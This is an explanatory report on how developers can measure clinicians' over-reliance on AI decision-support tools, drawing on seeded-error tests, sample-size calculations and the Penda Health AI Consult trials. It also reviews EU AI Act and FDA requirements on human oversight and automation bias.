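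A developer can watch clinicians work to learn when advice will still be useful. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, launched AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. Penda learned only after the launch that some clinicians wrote up their visits late, so a patient could be collecting medicine before the tool had checked the prescription (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). A few days of observation would probably have revealed this habit.

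Usability tests can reveal problems but are poor at measuring how common they are. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 health professionals tried a prototype that summarised a year of synthetic data on patients' exercise, sleep and blood pressure. They liked the quick overviews but worried about over-reliance. The study was not designed to evaluate clinical effectiveness. With 16 participants, a problem that affects one user in five has a 97% chance of appearing. But if 4 of the 16 accepted a wrong summary, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

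A simulation adds the pressures that written cases leave out, and can do so more realistically than a countdown. For example, a doctor might work through a two-hour queue of mock patients while answering calls from the ward and searching a full record for old test results.

Simulated errors should be spread throughout a test session, because clinicians' attention may change as it goes on. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of meetings in which physicians review each other's radiotherapy plans. Reviewers missed 45% of the simulated errors. How long they spent on a plan and whether they saw it early or late in the meeting seemed to affect how many errors they caught.

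Small live studies come last. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting these early studies of AI decision support, covers how people used the system as well as how accurate it was. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) followed the guideline in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, which evaluated AIFYA, a language-model system for newborn care, at two public health facilities in Kenya. The guideline makes such a study easier to judge, but it doesn't set a standard that a design must meet, so a well-reported study can still describe an unsafe design.

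### Why a silent trial can't measure reliance

Clinicians see no advice in a silent trial, so they can't over-rely on it. Suppose a developer has two versions of the pneumonia system that use the same model, but one shows its prediction immediately and the other waits for the doctor's diagnosis. A silent trial will produce identical results for both, even if one would mislead far more doctors.

In a silent trial in four Ugandan districts, an AI system interpreted cases of feverish illness while village health workers made their own assessments without seeing its output. According to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, an iAfrica article, the two agreed very often over four months, although the organisers have not published a figure. The pilot also exposed supply shortages and unreliable internet connections, which could have made even an accurate model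 useless.

The workers never saw the AI's answers, so deference can't explain their agreement with it. But the workers and the AI could make the same mistakes, so researchers need an independent check on each case to measure accuracy. The pilot's second phase will show workers the AI's interpretation, and researchers can't learn until then whether it improves workers' decisions or replaces their judgement.

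A developer can't safely replace that phase with a computer simulation, as Jabbour and colleagues' study of selective prediction showed.

The best use of a silent trial is to find out how the model fails on local patients. It also records what clinicians decide without AI, which gives later tests a baseline.

### How to build a seeded-error test

The errors used in a test should come from the model's real failures. In seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers simulated the AI, which gives them control over the errors but may make those errors easier or harder to spot than real ones. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 outputs from the first version of AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found real errors, including some that a person inventing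 errors would be unlikely to think of. In one, the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In others it misinterpreted measurements, for example treating an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude.

The reviewers judged 115 of the outputs potentially harmful. The most common problems were an unsuitable drug (54 outputs), a missing critical diagnosis (37) and a wrong diagnosis (17). A test with 12 seeded errors in roughly the same proportions would have six unsuitable drugs, four missing critical diagnoses and two wrong diagnoses.

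A sample of real errors may not include the rarest and most dangerous ones. To find these, a developer can use failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and typically rates each for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Baroudi and colleagues describe its use in preparing for automated radiotherapy planning. A high-scoring error belongs in the test even if the model has not yet made it.

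Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as the AI raising no alert when a patient's notes contain a dangerous drug combination. A test with only wrong recommendations would measure commission errors but miss cases where the lack of an alert falsely reassures clinicians. The test also needs plenty of correct advice, to measure under-reliance.

The test also needs a comparison group without AI, because clinicians would make some of the same errors alone. Researchers should assign clinicians to this group at random. In their selective prediction study, Jabbour and colleagues instead gave everyone the cases without AI first.

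Participants should know that the AI can be wrong, as they would in practice, but not which cases contain errors or how many there are. The introduction they receive can also reveal too much. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this by demonstrating their display on ordinary photographs, so clinicians learned to read the scores without seeing a medical prediction.

The developer should decide what result is acceptable before collecting any data, because a team that has already seen the results will be tempted to choose a limit that its product meets. For example, it might require that the share of dangerous drugs clinicians miss be at most 5 percentage points higher with AI than without it. The upper end of the confidence interval for this difference should fall below the limit, because a small study can easily produce a reassuring average by chance. The limit should depend on the harm involved,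 so it should be stricter for missed strokes than for unnecessary blood tests.

### How many clinicians a test needs

Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong advice with the current interface, and a developer hopes that a new one will reduce this to 20%. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.2. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 decisions.

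This formula treats every decision as independent. But a trusting clinician may accept one wrong recommendation after another, so three decisions by the same person provide less information than three by different people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different people) to 1 (identical). Researchers use it to calculate how much larger the study has to be:

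design effect = 1 + (wrong-advice decisions per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each clinician makes three decisions with wrong AI advice, and decisions by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.2. Each group then needs about 350 such decisions, or 117 clinicians. Comparing two interfaces would take 234 clinicians, and adding an equally large group without AI would bring the total to 351. The correlation is an assumption, so the developer should estimate it in a pilot.

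The study needs more clinicians if it is to measure negative consultations, because these can occur only when the clinician's first judgement is correct. If clinicians judge two-thirds of the cases correctly on their own, each provides about two useful decisions instead of three, and the study would need about 160 clinicians per group.

Showing each clinician 12 errors instead of three reduces the number of clinicians needed per group, but only to 51. At this correlation, each group needs at least 29 clinicians, however many errors each person sees.

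### Rare errors or a powerful test

Wrong advice from the AI should be rare in a test because it is rare in practice, and people probably check less after a long run of correct advice. But the sample size depends on how many decisions clinicians make with wrong advice, so making wrong advice rarer means adding many more cases with correct advice. The table shows the work involved if each clinician sees three cases with wrong advice and spends five minutes on every case.

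| Share of cases with wrong advice | Cases per clinician | Time per clinician | Cases judged by a group of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 30 minutes | 702 |
| 30% | 10 | 50 minutes | 1,170 |
| 10% | 30 | 2.5 hours | 3,510 |
| 5% | 60 | 5 hours | 7,020 |

Few clinicians will give five hours to a study. Researchers could show each clinician 20 cases that include only one error, which takes under two hours, but they would then need 290 clinicians per group. Most researchers accept an unrealistic error rate, and Jabbour and colleagues say they chose their mix of cases to give the study enough power.

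A high error rate in a test probably makes clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test may underestimate over-reliance. This is a bigger problem for predicting how many errors will reach patients than for comparing two interfaces, provided that suspicion affects both interfaces in the same way.

As a compromise, the developer can run the main comparison with frequent AI errors, then test the better interface on a smaller group with errors in 5% of cases. The smaller group can't precisely measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice, but it can reveal a large problem. If 40 clinicians each see one dangerous error and 30 accept it, that is enough to show that the design isn't ready. The developer can also begin with a run of correct advice to build trust, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

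### How published trials compare

Many published trials with clinicians are well below the size calculated above.

| Study | Clinicians | Cases with wrong advice per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Example calculation | 234 in two groups | 3 |
| Jabbour and colleagues' heat-map trial, 2023 | 457 in total | 3 |
| Jabbour and colleagues' selective prediction study, 2025 | 125 and 134 | 3 |
| Qazi, Ali and colleagues' nudge trial, 2026 | 72 in total | 3 |
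| Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice trial, 2025 | 44 in total | 3 in one group, none in the other |

The nudge trial graded each answer on a detailed scale, which gives more information per case than counting accepted errors. If it had counted accepted errors and split its physicians evenly, it could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a fall in accepted errors from 30% to about 13%. Detailed grading can therefore make a small trial worthwhile, but a non-significant result from a small trial is poor evidence that a design makes no difference.

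Even large studies can miss modest effects, as the wide confidence interval in the heat-map trial shows. To detect a fall in acceptance of AI errors from 30% to 25%, a developer would need about 500 clinicians per group, each shown three errors. Most companies can't run a study that large, so they will usually have to look for large effects or combine results from several studies.

### How testing changed AI Consult

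Penda's tool is one of the best-documented cases of clinical AI that changed through testing. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for three years and intern for one before treating patients independently. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, users clicked a button to ask GPT-4o for feedback.

Penda's quality team audited 100 visits and found no unsafe advice, but that result is compatible with a true rate of harmful outputs of up to 3%. The physicians in Agweyu and colleagues' review later judged 7.8% of outputs potentially harmful, and 2.5% a major safety concern. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the two results, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. A later check of the major concerns found that many were judgement calls, which is a reason to define "harmful" before an audit begins.

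Clinicians' final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 58% figure may reflect severe automation bias, but it also includes some mistakes that clinicians would have made without AI. In most of the major cases, the AI had failed to correct a mistake instead of recommending a new one, for example by endorsing a treatment already in the clinician's notes. The review had no comparison group to show how many of these mistakes would have happened anyway.

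For the second version, Penda made the tool run automatically. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing. Korom and colleagues describe how testing changed this design:

| What Penda noticed | What Penda changed |
|---|---|
| Advice came too late if the tool ran when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the plan | The tool ran each time a clinician finished a key section of the notes |
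| Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another while the clinician was still writing | Acknowledging an alert no longer triggered the tool |
| Missing details in the patient's history caused too many red alerts | Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | A green tick appeared when the tool had no concerns |
| The tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once | Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds |

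Penda discovered the last problem only by shadowing clinicians in the first month of live use, because earlier tests had too few simultaneous users. None of these problems concerned the model's medical knowledge, so testing its accuracy on written cases would have missed them all.

### What Penda measured

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its alerts without showing them. At first, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was similar in both groups, at 35% to 40%, so clinicians who saw the alerts were often not acting on them. Penda could not have learned this from a silent trial alone. After the technical fixes and a programme of coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

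Physicians who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These results from real care are encouraging, but the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda's main measure, the share of visits left with a red alert, tracks under-reliance. It can't detect over-reliance because it falls whether clinicians follow good alerts or bad ones. Physicians found no significant diagnostic error in 54% of the rated visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, so some clinicians may have been right to leave the alert unresolved. Penda also showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', which encouraged them to use the tool but could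 also encourage them to follow its alerts even when they were wrong.

The green tick carries the opposite risk, because a clinician who took it to mean that the treatment was correct would miss many errors. Physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green. Before using such a signal, a developer should show clinicians the same flawed plans with and without a green tick and compare how often they miss the errors.

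### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the second version with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

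Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). However, expert physicians gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes.

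The trial had enough power to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit. Co-author Bilal Mateen estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (WEMU, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). Rare outcomes, like rare AI errors, are hard to study in a live trial, so developers need vignette studies and simulations even when they can run one.

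The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged about 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified. Since so little of the advice was bad, clinicians probably relied too little on it in most of the unjustified decisions.

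No serious harm in the trial was due to the AI, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the tool is as safe as ordinary care. They had not set a safety margin in advance, and the trial was too small to measure rare harms.

### What changes over months

A vignette study lasts an hour or two, so it shows how clinicians respond while the design is still new to them. A seeded-error test with clinicians who have used the product for six months might give a very different result, but developers have to wait six months to run one.

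Over Penda's 11-week study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, with no similar fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have been learning what to write to avoid an alert. The most compliant tenth eventually left no red alerts unresolved, while the least compliant began to leave more of them unresolved towards the end of the study.

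Loss of skill is even harder to detect, because good advice from the AI can hide it. A doctor who has become worse at reading X-rays may perform well until the AI makes a mistake or goes down. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, and call for research into which designs would encourage them to keep reasoning for themselves. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test clinicians without AI before they start using it and again months later, and compare them with similar clinicians who never had it.

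Clinicians' reliance can also change when a new model replaces the one tested. To prepare for this, developers can equip the product before launch with a shadow mode and a log of each recommendation and final decision. They can also set aside seeded cases that no clinician has seen, to use after a major update.

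## What do regulators require of developers?

No general rule in the European Union or the United States clearly requires developers to measure how often clinicians catch an AI's errors. EU law will require developers to help users stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that users resist it. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device, it considers whether clinicians can check the software's recommendations. Older device guidance and standards come closest to requiring testing, but they cover over-reliance only if the developer identifies it as a risk.

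### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most AI medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions automation bias by name. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also enable the people responsible for oversight to:

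- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or override its output
- stop the system safely

The duty on automation bias covers users' awareness of the bias but not whether they resist it. A doctor can know about the bias and still accept wrong advice, as physicians trained in AI did in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial.

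The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. For the pneumonia system, the developer might add a step in which doctors record a diagnosis first, and tell hospitals to have a second doctor review certain cases. The hospital would then have to organise those reviews. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that the hospital must also give the people who oversee the system the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

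The developer controls the interface, but Article 14 doesn't specify which oversight measures the developer must build into it. A developer could leave most of the oversight to hospitals, for example by recommending training, if it could argue that this was proportionate to the risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that compliance tests will be complex.

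### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

Developers of AI in medical devices now have until 2 August 2028 to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a year longer than originally planned. The EU moved the deadline through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that would help developers comply were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same deadline for all high-risk systems in regulated products, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

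An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which now excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This doesn't exempt the pneumonia system, because AI can be high-risk either as a safety component or as a medical device in its own right, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

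The EU nearly stopped applying the AI Act's high-risk duties directly to medical devices. The Act lists product laws in two sections, and the duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, which includes device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving device law to Section B as part of a separate bill to simplify device regulation. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk duties would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted an act applying them. Parliament's March 2026 amendments to the Omnibus would also have moved device law to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*.

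On 7 May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to keep device law in Section A. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, concludes that the broad exemption will not happen. However, the Commission's bill is separate from the Omnibus and was still in progress in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so lawmakers could revisit the exemption.

The duties could also shrink without such a move, because the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Orrick reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin, to adopt the act that clarifies this. Developers may therefore have to design products before they know exactly which requirements will apply.

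### When US law treats decision support as a device

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding, explains the four criteria that software must meet to qualify:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
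3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The pneumonia system analyzes X-rays, so it fails Criterion 1 and is a device no matter how well it explains its output. But the FDA says a program that uses clinical guidelines to list tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms can qualify for the exclusion.

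The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet Criterion 4 describe the software's intended users and patients, the information it needs, and how they built and validated it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against information overload and advises putting the most useful information first.

These recommendations cover the information clinicians can see but not how they use it. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

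### What changed in the 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, and it reissued the new version on 29 January. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* and JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* describe the 2022 version.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
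|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A risk when software gives one answer instead of a list of options | A risk that grows when clinicians lack time to consider other information |
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails Criterion 3 | Software fails Criterion 4, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis |
| A single recommendation | Software fails Criterion 3 | Software still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |

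The change on time-critical decisions affects the reasoning more than the outcome. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is still a device. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is also a device, but software that estimates longer-term risk from routine data may avoid enforcement.

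The policy on single recommendations matters more for automation bias. The FDA's examples include software that suggests one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, according to the National Law Review. If the software makes that judgement wrongly, it will hide the alternatives from the clinician in the cases where they matter. But the 2022 preference for lists was not clearly safer, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

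### How over-reliance enters a risk analysis

Medical device developers usually follow two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62366-1 for the safety of the user interface. Both are voluntary, but following them is the normal way to show regulators that a company has dealt with these risks.

Under ISO 14971, a developer identifies how a device could cause harm, estimates how likely and severe that harm is, reduces unacceptable risks and checks that the controls work. This includes harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning predictable behaviour that the manufacturer did not intend. IEC 62366-1 defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected.

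Accepting a wrong prediction without checking it fits both definitions. IEC 62366-1 treats "abnormal use" separately, but the term covers only deliberate behaviour that no reasonable change to the interface could prevent. A doctor who ignores an instruction to verify does not necessarily meet that definition, because skipped checks are predictable and experiments show that the interface affects how often people accept wrong advice.

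For the pneumonia system, an entry in the risk analysis might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence of events | The model gives a patient with pneumonia a low score, and the doctor accepts it without examining the X-ray closely |
| Hazardous situation | The patient goes home without antibiotics |
| Possible harm | Sepsis or death |
| Design change | The score appears only after the doctor records a diagnosis |
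| Evidence that it works | Doctors accept fewer wrong scores in a seeded-error test |

The estimated risk depends on how often doctors accept wrong scores. Suppose the model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of all patients, doctors accept half of these scores, and 5% of the patients they send home untreated come to serious harm. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000 patients. If doctors accepted only 10% of the wrong scores, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. To estimate the risk, a developer therefore needs to test the model with doctors as well as measure its error rate.

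ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk:

1. Make the design itself safer, for example by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong.
2. Add a protective measure to the device, such as a prompt when the doctor and the AI disagree.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

Safer design comes before warnings because a warning works only if the user reads it, remembers it and acts on it every time. An on-screen line such as "AI can make mistakes" still counts as safety information, even though it is part of the interface. The ranking doesn't prove that a particular design change works, so the standard requires developers to check that their controls are effective.

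### The FDA's human factors guidance

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its main guidance on testing devices with users, the FDA asks developers to identify "critical tasks", those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Developers improve the design through early tests, then validate the final interface with representative users in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group, such as doctors and nurses. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask participants what went wrong.

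If the list of critical tasks for a clinical AI product includes "recognise a wrong prediction", the test has to contain wrong predictions. A product whose list includes only "find the score" and "open the X-ray" could pass without any participant seeing an AI error.

A usability test this small can't measure over-reliance precisely. Even if all 15 doctors caught a seeded error, the true share who would miss it could be as high as about 22%. The guidance asks developers to investigate why each mistake happened and whether a better design could prevent it, but it sets no maximum error rate.

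### Could other rules require measured evidence?

Article 9 of the AI Act will require developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. A developer could measure the share of wrong predictions that clinicians accept, but because the article doesn't mention over-reliance, the developer could also measure only the model's accuracy.

For some software that reads medical images, the FDA has recommended studies in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the AI. These studies measure clinicians' performance, although an average score can still hide negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI's advice.

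A developer can use the existing rules to justify a seeded-error test. Article 14 identifies automation bias as a risk, ISO 14971 requires developers to check that their risk controls work, and the FDA's human factors guidance provides a place to report the results. None of the three specifies how many errors clinicians must catch, but a regulator can still ask a company for more evidence during a review.

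### The argument over lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation delays useful products. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), though Covington doesn't consider the guidance a fundamental deregulatory shift. In the EU, the trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wants AI requirements to apply to medical technology through device law alone, rather than through two parallel sets of obligations. MedTech Dive reports that the Commission expects its wider revision of device law to save about €3.3 billion a year.

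Patients miss the benefits of a useful tool while it is delayed. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, correct alerts helped students catch many more dangerous drugs. If device law already requires a company to control foreseeable use errors, a second set of documents on user awareness may add little protection, because duplicate paperwork is unlikely to make a doctor check a prediction.

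The main criticism of the US approach is that clinicians who can review a recommendation often won't. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the January guidance, accepts the principle behind Criterion 4 but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and that automation bias is real. Even clinicians who open the evidence may follow a wrong recommendation, since many students in the prescribing experiment opened it and still followed a false alarm.

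Clinicians' ability to review AI output may also decline over time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues that as AI takes over the routine reading of bone marrow samples, pathologists may lose the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. A person would still be in charge of each diagnosis, but would be a weaker safeguard. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Neither Criterion 4 nor a short validation test would detect such a decline.

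This criticism is most serious for software that meets all four US criteria, because such software can reach hospitals without FDA premarket review. No regulator has to check beforehand whether clinicians examine its recommendations or just accept them. The FDA could address this without regulating more products as devices, by recommending a seeded-error test where it now says developers may need usability testing.
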